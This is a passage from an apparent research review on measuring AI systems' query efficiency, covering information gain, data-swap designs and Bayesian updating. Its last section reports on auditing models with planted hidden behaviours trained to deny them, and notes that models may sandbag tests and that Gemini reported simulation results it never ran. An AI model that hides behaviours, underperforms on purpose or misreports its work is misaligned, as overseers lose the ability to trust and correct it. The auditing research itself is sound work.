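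A procedure that calls the model more often can still take less time. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm made 32 to 78 calls per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the agent, but usually finished sooner because its calls were shorter. They ran the two on different computers, so the times are only a rough guide. The extra computation is easier to justify when each query is a laboratory experiment than when a user is waiting for the next question.

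### Do stronger models still benefit?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from older or small models. In 20 Questions, BED-LLM's gain over direct prompting was 40 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B, but it was slightly larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. Its gain over prompting the model to reason first was smaller for the stronger model in both pairs, falling from 34 to 26 points for the Llama models and from 26 to 23 for the GPT models.

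On CodeARC, the algorithm's advantage over the agent was about 8 points for both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. In this main test, Chan and Cotterell used ten examples to help draw the sample of inputs, although the algorithm saw only one. When they drew the sample using only the visible example, the advantage stayed at about 8 points for the 7B model but fell to about 3 for the 32B model.

The Battleship study by Grand and colleagues gives a stronger reason to expect smaller gains. Without help, GPT-5's questions were as informative as those that software selected for Llama 4 Scout, and nearly as informative as the game allows. A procedure that only improves the choice of question could therefore add little.

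That may not hold where finding a good query takes a lot of calculation, as in Murphy's simulations. His agent uses a much newer language model than the other methods here, but he didn't systematically study how the choice of model affects the results. A strong model that can run code could also write its own program to fit equations and compare experiments. To test whether an external procedure still helps, an evaluator should give the model alone the same tools and computing time.

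## Does a poor score come from the queries or from the inference?

Two systems can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose the hidden threshold is t = 9 and the budget is four queries. System A asks about x = 8, 12, 10 and 9, which is enough to identify t, but it misreads the last answer and concludes that t = 10. System B asks about x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, correctly concludes that t is at least 5, and guesses t = 10 from the 12 remaining thresholds. Any test of the final answer gives both systems the same score, even though A's error came from its inference and B's from its choice of queries.

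With 16 possible thresholds, an evaluator can tell poor queries from poor inference by listing the thresholds that remain possible after each answer, but most tasks have no such list. Withholding the answers until the model has chosen all its queries, as in ORACLE's comparison, shows whether the model adapts its queries but not how well it uses the answers. A more direct method is to give one system the data that another collected.

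### Swapping the data

The method comes from psychology. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) had some people learn a category from examples they chose and others from examples they were given. They also tested "yoked" participants, each of whom saw exactly the same sequence of examples as someone who had chosen it. The two people in each pair had the same data, so a consistent difference in what they learned must come from the act of choosing.

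A crossed design applies this to two AI systems. Each system makes predictions from its own data, from the other's data and from data that an optimal selector gathered. The accuracies below are invented.

| System that predicts | Data from A | Data from B | Data from optimal selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 90% |

An ordinary benchmark would show only that A and B both score 60% with their own data. B scores 20 points higher than A in each column, where both use the same data, so B is better at inference. In each row, the same predictor scores 20 points higher with A's data than with B's, so A chooses better queries. Combining A's queries with B's inference gives 80%, more than either system achieves alone.

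The last column shows how much each system could gain from better queries. Optimal data raise A's accuracy by 10 points and B's by 30. If those data are enough to determine every answer, the remaining errors, 30 points for A and 10 for B, come from inference.

The effects don't always add up so neatly. Suppose A scores 30% with B's data instead of 40%, and B scores 70% with A's data instead of 80%. A's data are now worth 30 points more than B's when A predicts, but only 10 points more when B does. This is an interaction, meaning that the value of the data depends on who uses them. If $P_{ij}$ is the accuracy of system i with data from system j, the advantage of using one's own data is

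$$\frac{P_{AA} + P_{BB}}{2} - \frac{P_{AB} + P_{BA}}{2} = 60 - 50 = 10 \text{ points}$$

Each system and each data set appears once in each average, so general differences in queries and inference cancel out. The result is zero in the original table. Accuracies close to 0% or 100% can also produce an interaction, because they have little room to fall or rise further.

A fair data swap requires the same number of queries from each system. Each system must also read all the data in a fresh session, even data it collected itself, so that it doesn't have its notes from collecting it. The "optimal" selector is optimal only for an assumed hypothesis class and an ideal user of the data. A different predictor may do better with different data, as in the Model Discovery Agent's data swap.

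### Why data can help its collector more

Two ideal Bayesian learners with the same prior reach the same conclusion from the same data, regardless of which one chose the queries, because the posterior depends only on the prior, the queries and the answers. If the learner that chose the queries does better, the two must differ in some other way.

The collector and the recipient may be considering different hypotheses. Suppose the hidden function returns 1 when x is at least 5. The collector considers only thresholds, so it asks about x = 4 and x = 5, gets 0 and 1, and concludes that the threshold is 5. The recipient also thinks the function might return 1 for odd numbers, which fits both answers. It would have asked about x = 6 to distinguish the two hypotheses, but the collector had no reason to.

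Markant and Gureckis call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. They show with models of human learning that it can make people's own selections more useful to them than someone else's. In their experiment, the effect of choosing depended on the category's structure. MacDonald and Frank replicated the advantage of active learning in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* The bias can do harm when the collector's hypotheses are wrong, as with the false hypotheses in BBQ-Bench, because the collector then gathers data on questions that don't matter.

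The collector may also have drawn conclusions between queries that the record doesn't include. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested 306 adults on a machine that certain objects switch on. In the harder version, the machine switched on only when all of these objects were on it at once. Among people who ran their own tests, 69% identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests. With 51 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 5 to 43 percentage points.

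A third group proposed tests but received the outcomes of another person's tests. Only 12% found the right objects, which is hardly better than guessing. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the planner sees its result. But people who mistook an outcome for the result of their own test would have been misled, which could explain why this group did worse than the people who only watched.

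The same study ran six language models only as explorers, so it can't show whether models gain from choosing their own tests. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 people. The paper ranks the strongest models below "top" human participants, but it defines "top" participants as those who got everything right.

### Programs, formal languages and equations

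Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, brought the yoked design to language models. They used three kinds of hidden system:

- 100 small programs that take a list of numbers, such as one that returns the third number.
- 46 formal languages, which are rules for allowed strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
- Equations for the value of a basket of goods, $U = (\sum_i a_i x_i^r)^{1/r}$. A query names two baskets, and the answer is the more valuable one. The model must find the weights $a_i$ and the exponent r.

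In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. In the active condition, it received 10 and then made as many as 50 queries of its own. Another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of programs and languages, while equations were scored by the error in their constants.

With passive data, GPT-4o started ahead of Bayesian inference on programs and languages, probably because of its prior knowledge. It stopped improving after about ten examples, while the Bayesian models kept improving on all three tasks. GPT-4o didn't choose these examples, so its queries can't explain the gap. However, the Bayesian models had a hypothesis class that contained the right answer, which GPT-4o had to find for itself. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests treat three reruns as the sample, so they are weak evidence of whether the result would hold for new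 hidden systems.

GPT-4o's failure on one program came from poor inference. Given the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, the program returned 5, the third number. GPT-4o concluded that the program sorts the list first and returns the third-smallest number, which would be 51. The data already contradicted this rule, so GPT-4o didn't need a better query to reject it. Geng and colleagues classed 17 of 20 failures on programs as overcomplicated rules like this one. They attributed 16 of 20 failures on equations to neglecting the data.

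Active querying improved GPT-4o's results on all three tasks. For formal languages, part of this gain may come from the type of information received rather than the choice of query, because a query could reveal that a string was forbidden, while the random examples were all allowed strings.

Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o's data to other learners:

- The Bayesian models did not consistently learn more from these data than from random examples, so GPT-4o's queries were not especially informative in general.
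- A fresh copy of GPT-4o, which saw the data without the original reasoning, did worse on all three tasks than GPT-4o had done while querying.
- Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as with random examples, or slightly better, but consistently worse than when it made its own queries.

The result for the fresh copy is the most informative, because a difference between two models' hypotheses can't easily explain it. Geng and colleagues attribute it to the model refining its beliefs as it queries. But the active model also stopped to reason after every five queries, so it had more opportunity to think. Showing the fresh copy the same data five answers at a time, with the same pauses, would separate the two explanations. The Llama experiment is only half of a crossed design, since GPT-4o never received Llama's data.

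The kind of reasoning mattered too. Letting the model analyze freely before querying raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages, compared with no reasoning. Having it write its current hypothesis as Python code lowered the score on programs to 19.2. In a fourth task, where the hidden property was the rules of a board game, active querying brought no improvement. Geng and colleagues suggest that composing a query was too hard there, because the model had to set up a board, propose a move and predict the result.

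### Queries that seek confirmation

Results from Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, described earlier, suggest that the choice of queries matters. Participants whose first announced rule was correct had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24. This doesn't prove that better queries caused the success, because people who reason well may be better at both choosing triples and interpreting the answers.

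The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A player might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". A natural first guess, such as "vertebrates", is too narrow, and only examples outside it can refute it. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of 100 games. Models that mostly proposed examples fitting their guess won less often (correlation −0.78 across the 12 models), but this may be partly because stronger models also draw better conclusions.

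Jhaveri and colleagues tried to change the queries directly. They trained models only on the turns in which a model prompted to think in opposites proposed a triple. The trained models were better at finding rules, but the training examples included written reasoning, and the training affected more than queries. On a set of competition mathematics problems, which involve no queries, the smaller model solved 60% within five retries after training, up from 33% before.

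*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an adaptation of Wason's task for language models, tests the two skills more directly by swapping data between models. For each of 50 hidden rules about three numbers, a model may test up to 30 triples and gets one final guess. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 rules. Banatt and colleagues then removed the reasoning from each model's record and asked other models to guess the rule from the triples and answers alone.

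OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 rules when it did the whole task and 19 when it received triples chosen by another OpenAI model, chatgpt-4o-latest. It did less well with a replay of its own triples. This pattern is the opposite of a collector's advantage and resembles system B in the invented table, whose poor queries held back its good inference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance fell more than other models' when it had to work without its original reasoning, which suggests that its success depended heavily on what it had worked out along the way.

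The result for o1-mini is suggestive but uncertain, because 19 successes on 50 rules give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 52%, and this pairing stood out among many. The models also chose how many triples to test. On average, chatgpt-4o-latest tested about 14 and o1-mini about 12, so the borrowed records contained slightly more data.

### Do agents update as Bayes' rule requires?

The models in these swaps date from 2024. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested inference in newer models by taking the choice of queries out of their hands. The model states its probabilities, and software picks the query with the highest expected information gain (EIG) under them. Filbry and colleagues compare the model with two Bayesian calculations. One applies Bayes' rule to the same answers that the model received. The other also chooses its own queries. Writing p for the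 final probability of the true hypothesis, the model's total shortfall splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{own queries}} - p_{\text{model}} = (p_{\text{own queries}} - p_{\text{same data}}) + (p_{\text{same data}} - p_{\text{model}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from worse queries and the second is the loss from worse inference. Here, inference errors also cause the loss from queries, because the software uses the model's probabilities to choose them. Filbry and colleagues report the total of the two losses, and separately measure how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones given the same data.

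They first checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because controlling at least 75% includes controlling at least 70%. Most sets of related answers from separate conversations had such contradictions. When the answers came from one conversation, only 10% of sets did for Gemini and about 3% for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. An evaluator should therefore ask for all the probabilities in the same conversation.

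The main tests were 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets, and ProteinWorld, in which the model has to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. In ProteinWorld, the model is given the prior and the probability of every result for each protein, so the correct posterior is known. In 20 Questions, the posterior used for comparison comes from the model's own judgements about individual answers, so the test measures only whether the model is consistent with itself.

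Without written reasoning, all five open models updated their probabilities badly. By the end of both tasks, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian agent did. In one example, a single measurement left two of four proteins plausible, with correct probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but gave the correct figures to three decimal places with it. With reasoning, Gemma also matched the Bayesian agent throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions in 20 Questions.

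In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities after two experiments.

| Protein | Bayes' rule | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
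| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

When Gemini could not run code, it correctly chose to use a simulation but reported results without running one. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right, and under Bayes' rule no later answer could raise that probability. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer.

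These results show that reasoning models can do the calculation, given code where necessary. But ProteinWorld supplies all the hypotheses, so it doesn't test whether a model would think of the right one. Thinking of the right hypothesis was a large part of the difficulty with hidden programs and rules.

Filbry and colleagues also compared BED-LLM with using a single prompt to have a reasoning model go through the same steps itself. With three recent open models, the single prompt did as well as BED-LLM in 20 Questions, and better at some stages. Much of BED-LLM's large gains with 2024 models therefore probably came from making up for weaknesses that reasoning has since reduced, at least in this game.

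## When does expected information gain mislead as a standard?

To score a query by its expected information gain (EIG), an evaluator has to choose a prior, a hypothesis class, which quantity is worth knowing and how far ahead to look. If any of these choices doesn't fit the system's situation, a poor query can score higher than a sensible one.

### The evaluator's prior and the system's

Suppose a hidden rule accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The system is told that the rule is "even", "multiple of 4", "greater than 10" or "greater than 15", but not how likely each one is, so it treats the four as equally likely. The evaluator, who wrote the program that picks the rule, knows that it picks "even" 50% of the time, "multiple of 4" 40% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

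| Number asked about | Rules that accept it | EIG, system's prior | EIG, evaluator's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | even | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 8 | even, multiple of 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 13 | greater than 10 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 14 | even, greater than 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Given the information the system has, 8 is a perfect query, but the evaluator would assign it 0.53 bits of regret. A system that happened to query 14 would have almost no regret, although its information gave it no reason to prefer 14 to 8. The difference between the two systems' scores would be due to luck.

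EIG can mislead in BoxingGym because Gandhi and colleagues calculate it from the model that generates each environment's data, which the agent may not know. In some runs, the agent is told only that it will receive, for example, three unnamed values. The researchers acknowledge that EIG assumes a correct model of the outcomes and reply that their data come from such a model, but this doesn't account for what the agent could have known.

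The simplest solution is to tell the system the prior. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate EIG from what the system has been told, or ask it to state its own probabilities, as Filbry and colleagues did. But a system can have no regret under its own prior even if that prior is poor. For example, a system convinced that the rule concerned size would ask about 13 to separate "greater than 10" from "greater than 15", and it would score perfectly. Regret under the system's prior measures how well it acts on its beliefs, while regret under the true prior also depends on how good those beliefs are. A query like 14 does well under both priors.

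### When the truth lies outside the hypothesis class

In that example, the true rule was on the list. The consequences can be worse when it isn't, because a system that chooses queries by EIG may never collect data that expose the omission.

Suppose a system has to learn how an output y depends on an input x between 0 and 4. It assumes a straight line, but y actually follows the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus a little noise. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses this curve and this wrong assumption in one experiment. A straight line's least certain prediction is always at one end of the range, so the query with the highest EIG is always x = 0 or x = 4. The curve equals 1 at both ends, so the system concludes that y is 1 everywhere. New answers keep fitting this conclusion because the system never queries x = 2, where the true value is 3.

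An evaluator who made the same assumption would penalise the query that could reveal the curve. Suppose the slope and intercept have standard normal priors and the noise has variance 0.1. After one query at each end, x = 4 has an EIG of 0.50 bits and x = 2 has 0.28, so querying x = 2 adds 0.22 bits of regret.

Tang and colleagues split the resulting prediction error into three parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function in the assumed class and f̂ the function the system learns. Averaged over the inputs in the test,

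$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first term is the error that no amount of data can remove, because the class does not contain the true function. The second comes from learning something other than the best function in the class. The third is positive if these two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to offset each other.

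If the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the best straight line is flat at y = 2.33 and has a mean squared error of 0.36. The line learned from the ends, y = 1, has an error of 2.13. The second term accounts for nearly all of the difference, because the third is zero for straight lines. Learning from many random inputs would bring the system close to the best line, so choosing queries by EIG makes the error about six times as large here.

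Rainforth and colleagues explain that experimental design is especially sensitive to a wrong model because it uses the model twice, to choose the data and to interpret them. They add that the badly chosen queries don't make the conclusions wrong if somebody later analyses the data with a correct model. In the example, an analyst who allowed for curves would find that the data don't determine the curvature, and would know to query the middle.

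### Experiments with wrong models

Tang and colleagues compared expected information gain (EIG) with random queries and two methods of their own, R-I and R-IDeA. R-I lowers the score of queries that would make the data less like the test inputs. R-IDeA does the same and also favours queries expected to offset the model's error. When they fitted a straight line to a curve, R-I gave better predictions than EIG or random queries, and R-IDeA gave the best.

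R-IDeA also did best at locating sound sources and at choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the sound task, the plain EIG system's error rose slightly as it collected more data. But R-IDeA's data were the least like the test inputs in both tasks, so unrepresentative data can't fully explain poor predictions.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the system learns from answers as well as how it chooses queries. They replace Bayes' rule with

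$$\pi(\theta \mid x, y) \propto \pi(\theta)\, e^{-\omega\, \ell_\theta(x, y)}$$

where ℓ measures how badly hypothesis θ fits the answer and ω sets how much each answer counts. Bayes' rule is the special case in which ω is 1 and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. With the unreliable threshold function, setting ω to 0.5 and keeping that ℓ would make the system 75% sure after one answer instead of 90%. Other choices of ℓ give less weight to answers far from what the system expected. The system then chooses queries by a version of EIG based on the new rule.

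The new method was tested on four problems. When some measurements were corrupted, it found both hidden signal sources in the illustrated example, while ordinary expected information gain (EIG) failed to find both. It also predicted better than ordinary EIG in a drug-sampling task where half of the measurements could be outliers. But when the model was correct, the new method did worse on that task because it learned too slowly. Ordinary EIG also did well in the source task when the assumed noise was only slightly wrong.

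Barlas and colleagues included R-IDeA in their comparison, and on their drug-sampling task with a wrong model, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the chart. The two papers measure error differently, and their models may be wrong in different ways, but the results suggest that a method that protects against one kind of mistake may not protect against another.

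*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game against an opponent who may distort the assumed model by a limited amount, and chooses the query with the highest information gain in the worst case. The opponent concentrates the distortion on the queries that look most informative, which lowers the score of a query that is informative only if the model is exactly right. However, someone still has to decide how much distortion to allow.

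### Checks, wider classes and random queries

The Model Discovery Agent looks for new hypotheses when its predictions fail, but this check can detect failures only at the points the system queries. In the straight-line example, every check at x = 0 and x = 4 would pass.

A few random queries solve this problem. One query drawn uniformly between 0 and 4 has a 71% chance of landing where the true value differs from the system's prediction by more than 1, about three times the typical noise, and two such queries raise the chance to 91%. Random queries also limit how unrepresentative the data can be. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on prediction error that grows with the largest ratio of an input's frequency in the test to its frequency in the data. This ratio is infinite if a system never queries the middle, but at most 10 if it draws one query in ten from the test inputs. The proof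 covers independent samples rather than adaptive queries, so the bound is only a guide here.

A wider hypothesis class lets the system look for its own mistake. If the system considered curves as well as lines, asking about x = 2 would have a high EIG because the two kinds of function can differ there. Huan and colleagues describe a less demanding option: keep the model but increase its assumed noise to allow for model error.

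Widening the class of models helps only if the system seeks information about which model is right. In the simulations in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an agent had to work out a hidden rule. When it sought information only about the current state of its surroundings and the numerical parameters of its models, it still found two rules plausible after 32 trials. Information about parameters let it eliminate many unlikely rules but not choose between the last few.

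*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) therefore proposes two measures to use alongside EIG. The first is the information gained or lost relative to the truth when the design model is wrong. The second is how well an experiment would reveal that the model has failed, which an evaluator could use to give credit for a query like x = 2.

If a benchmark's generator is known, the evaluator can always include the truth in the class of hypotheses used for scoring. The benchmark can then measure misspecification as a fault in the system's beliefs. Misspecification becomes a problem for the standard itself when the evaluator doesn't know the generator, because the scoring class may exclude the truth.

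### Information that doesn't help

EIG counts every bit equally, whether or not it helps with the task. The bet and final-guess examples showed this for the threshold function. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) gives a case where the question with the highest EIG is not the one that gives the best chance of a correct answer.

A creature is a glom with probability 0.7 and a fizo with probability 0.3. The player may ask one question and must then name the species. About 57% of gloms and no fizos wear a hula hoop. About 95% of gloms and 56% of fizos drink iced tea.

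| Question | EIG, in bits | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| Does it wear a hula hoop? | 0.28 | 70% |
| Does it drink iced tea? | 0.16 | 80% |

If the creature wears a hula hoop, it is certainly a glom, but the player would have guessed that anyway. If it doesn't, the two species are equally likely, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Asking about tea never identifies the species with certainty, but a "no" makes "fizo" the better guess.

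When the purpose is known, the evaluator can replace EIG with the value of information, which also helps in deciding when to stop. EIG is never negative, so by itself it gives no reason to stop while anything remains uncertain, whereas an answer can be worth less than the resources needed to get it. But stating the purpose precisely is hard, as Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) warn in their guide to Bayesian experimental design.

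Some systems change what they are trying to learn partway through. In *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a system asks questions to identify what an unclear image shows. At first it picks the question with the most EIG per unit of cost. Once one of the 33 candidates passes a confidence threshold, it picks the question that best separates that candidate from the average of the other 32, again relative to cost. This second measure is equivalent to EIG about whether the leading candidate is right, with both answers treated as equally likely.

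### Queries that only prepare for others

Single-step EIG is zero for a query that reveals nothing itself but makes a better one possible. Suppose the system can ask ordinary questions about the 16 thresholds, or spend one turn unlocking a device that will then display t. It already knows how the device works, so unlocking it has an EIG of zero and a regret of 1 bit. But unlocking the device and then reading it identifies t in two turns, while halving takes four.

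The guarantees for greedy selection assume that every query is available from the start. Interactive games routinely break this assumption, so the guarantees don't apply to them. A player may have to cross a room before trying a switch, and scoring each step by its own expected information gain would count the whole walk as wasted.

The remedy is to calculate the EIG of a whole plan. Over two turns, unlocking and then reading the device yields 4 bits, while two halving questions yield 2. But the amount of calculation grows quickly with the length of the plan. With 16 possible queries and two answers to each, there are 32 combinations for one turn and 32,768 for three. If looking ahead takes too much computation, the evaluator should score complete runs by the number of queries they use instead of scoring each query separately.

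### Do people ask by EIG?

Psychologists have debated for decades whether EIG describes good human questioning. The debate began with another of Peter Wason's puzzles, the selection task. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only A and 7 can break the rule. In a 1970 study, 4% of participants chose exactly these two, while 46% chose A and 2.

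*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) argued that the popular choice makes sense if people want information rather than a counterexample. In the paper's model, either the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated. The EIG of each card depends on how common vowels and even numbers are. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases, with both hypotheses equally likely. The percentages are the share of cards with a vowel and the share of consonant cards with an even number.

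| Card | EIG if both are 10% | EIG if both are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A (vowel) | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 (even) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 (odd) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K (consonant) | 0 | 0 |

If vowels and even numbers are rare, the 2 is more informative than the 7, which matches what most people choose. If they are common, the most informative cards are the ones logic prescribes. Oaksford and Chater assume that people treat such properties as rare, arguing that the properties that matter in everyday causes and effects usually are.

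The psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that the model used the wrong standard and couldn't explain some of the data. Donald Laming, also a psychologist, argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater defended their assumptions, offered an equivalent measure of information and modified the model to fit the disputed data.

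Nelson recalculated a later version of Oaksford and Chater's model with several other measures of a question's usefulness, including the improvement in the chance of a correct guess. All of them ranked the cards in the same order, so people's choices in this task don't show that they follow EIG in particular. In his simulations with random probabilities, the measures ranked the questions differently in only 7% of cases with two possible questions, but in over 99% with 15. A benchmark that offers only a few obvious queries may therefore fail to show which standard a system follows.

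Nelson then asked 151 students to rank questions on which the measures disagreed. The rankings of 32% matched EIG exactly, and those of 27% matched the improvement in the chance of a correct guess. None matched diagnosticity, a measure based on likelihood ratios that many earlier researchers had used. The experiment therefore supports EIG over diagnosticity, but not clearly over the improvement in the chance of a correct guess. Diagnosticity also has a serious flaw as a standard because, unlike EIG, it gives infinite value to any question that might rule out a hypothesis, even if the chance of that is only 7 in 100,000.

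In *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018) credit the theory with many successes but consider it incomplete. People often start asking questions before they have any list of hypotheses, and EIG can't be calculated without one. Coenen and colleagues also observe that researchers have often adopted assumptions that make people's behaviour look reasonable. The same could happen with AI systems, since an evaluator who can adjust the prior afterwards can make many poor queries look optimal. Evaluators should fix the prior and the hypothesis class before they see any runs.

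### Choosing a reference

Expected information gain is the best standard when the evaluator can list or simulate the hypotheses, knows what the system was told, and wants to find out which queries were wasteful. It works best when every query is available throughout and the task is to identify the target itself.

A theoretical minimum is a better standard than expected information gain for judging the total number of queries, if the hypothesis class is small enough to calculate one. It needs no prior if the evaluator uses the worst case, and it gives proper credit to queries that prepare for later ones. It still depends on the hypothesis class, as the disputed minimum for a cubic showed.

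When nobody can calculate the minimum, a strong algorithm can show what is achievable. The algorithm must have the same information and budget as the AI system. Otherwise it may do better because its designers gave it the right hypothesis class, an advantage the Bayesian models had over GPT-4o in the study by Geng and colleagues. An AI system may also outperform the algorithm, so matching the algorithm doesn't prove a system is optimal.

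Human play is the most useful reference when nobody can write down the hypotheses, as in an unfamiliar game. The evaluator doesn't need a prior, because people bring their own expectations. But those expectations may suit the game unusually well, and a system can also do better than people. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found in *Do people ask good questions?* that participants rarely came up with the best question by a Bayesian standard, although they strongly preferred the best ones when judging questions they hadn't written. A system that only matches people may therefore still ask more questions than it needs.

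## How efficiently do AI auditors uncover a hidden behaviour in another model?

An AI auditor uses active elicitation on another AI model. The hidden target is a behaviour, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests, and each query is a prompt to that model.

An auditor can't list all the hypotheses in advance, because a model might have almost any behaviour that a person could describe. The auditor therefore can't calculate the minimum number of queries needed to find the behaviour, and can calculate a prompt's expected information gain (EIG) only by assuming a shortlist of hypotheses. Developers may also have trained the model not to admit the behaviour, which makes asking about it directly useless, and some models may deliberately underperform in tests.

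The model's answers are also random. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain behaviour, and knows a prompt that would trigger it. If the behaviour would appear in every response to that prompt, one query has an EIG of 1 bit. If it would appear in 10% of responses, the EIG falls to 0.05 bits, and at 1% it falls to 0.005 bits. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses, the auditor has to send the prompt 299 times. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, and some appeared in only 1% of responses to the prompts that triggered them.

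### Auditing models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56 audited models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context, as with one model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour. They taught the model the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model admitting it. In their March 2026 summary, they report that before this further training, models taught from documents admitted the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those taught from conversations to about 9%. The stronger kind of further training reduced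 these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It can always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that at least one describes the planted behaviour. Each condition has 896 runs, 16 per audited model.

| Extra tool | Success |
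|---|---|
| Text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor's side supplies, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Replies after an internal adjustment towards honesty | 22.3% |

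The batch tools use a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the auditor receives all the answers. Tools that read or adjust the audited model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against admitting their hidden behaviour.

The audited model's training affected success as much as the tool did. The average success rate was 51.3% on models taught the behaviour from documents and then given the weaker further training, and 22.2% on models taught it from conversations and then given the stronger further training. In this second group, which was the hardest, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

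These figures come from the revised paper. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a fault in the training data made some models add invented user messages to their replies, so they retrained those models and reran all the experiments. The success rate for plain chat is now 35.5%, down from roughly 37% in the March summary.

### Success without a query count

AuditBench measures how often auditors succeed, but not how many queries they use. Every run ends after the auditor has written the same amount of text, and text that the tools return doesn't count towards the limit. One call to a batch tool can send 100 prompts, while one chat message sends only one. The batch tools may therefore lead partly because they send far more queries, and a ranking by success per query could look different. In the Petri condition, the researchers also ran about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model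 before the auditor started, so those queries fall outside the limit too.

An auditor allowed ten guesses can also succeed without making informative queries. If it always submitted the same ten common concerns, and these covered three of the 14 behaviours, it would score 21%. To measure efficiency, an evaluator could log every prompt that reaches the audited model, collect guesses after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts, and plot the success rate against the number of prompts.

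### When good evidence doesn't help

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the evidence separately by running each tool on fixed prompts and having a model guess the behaviour from the tool's output alone.

The gap exists partly because the auditor neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one-at-a-time text completion, the auditor never used it.

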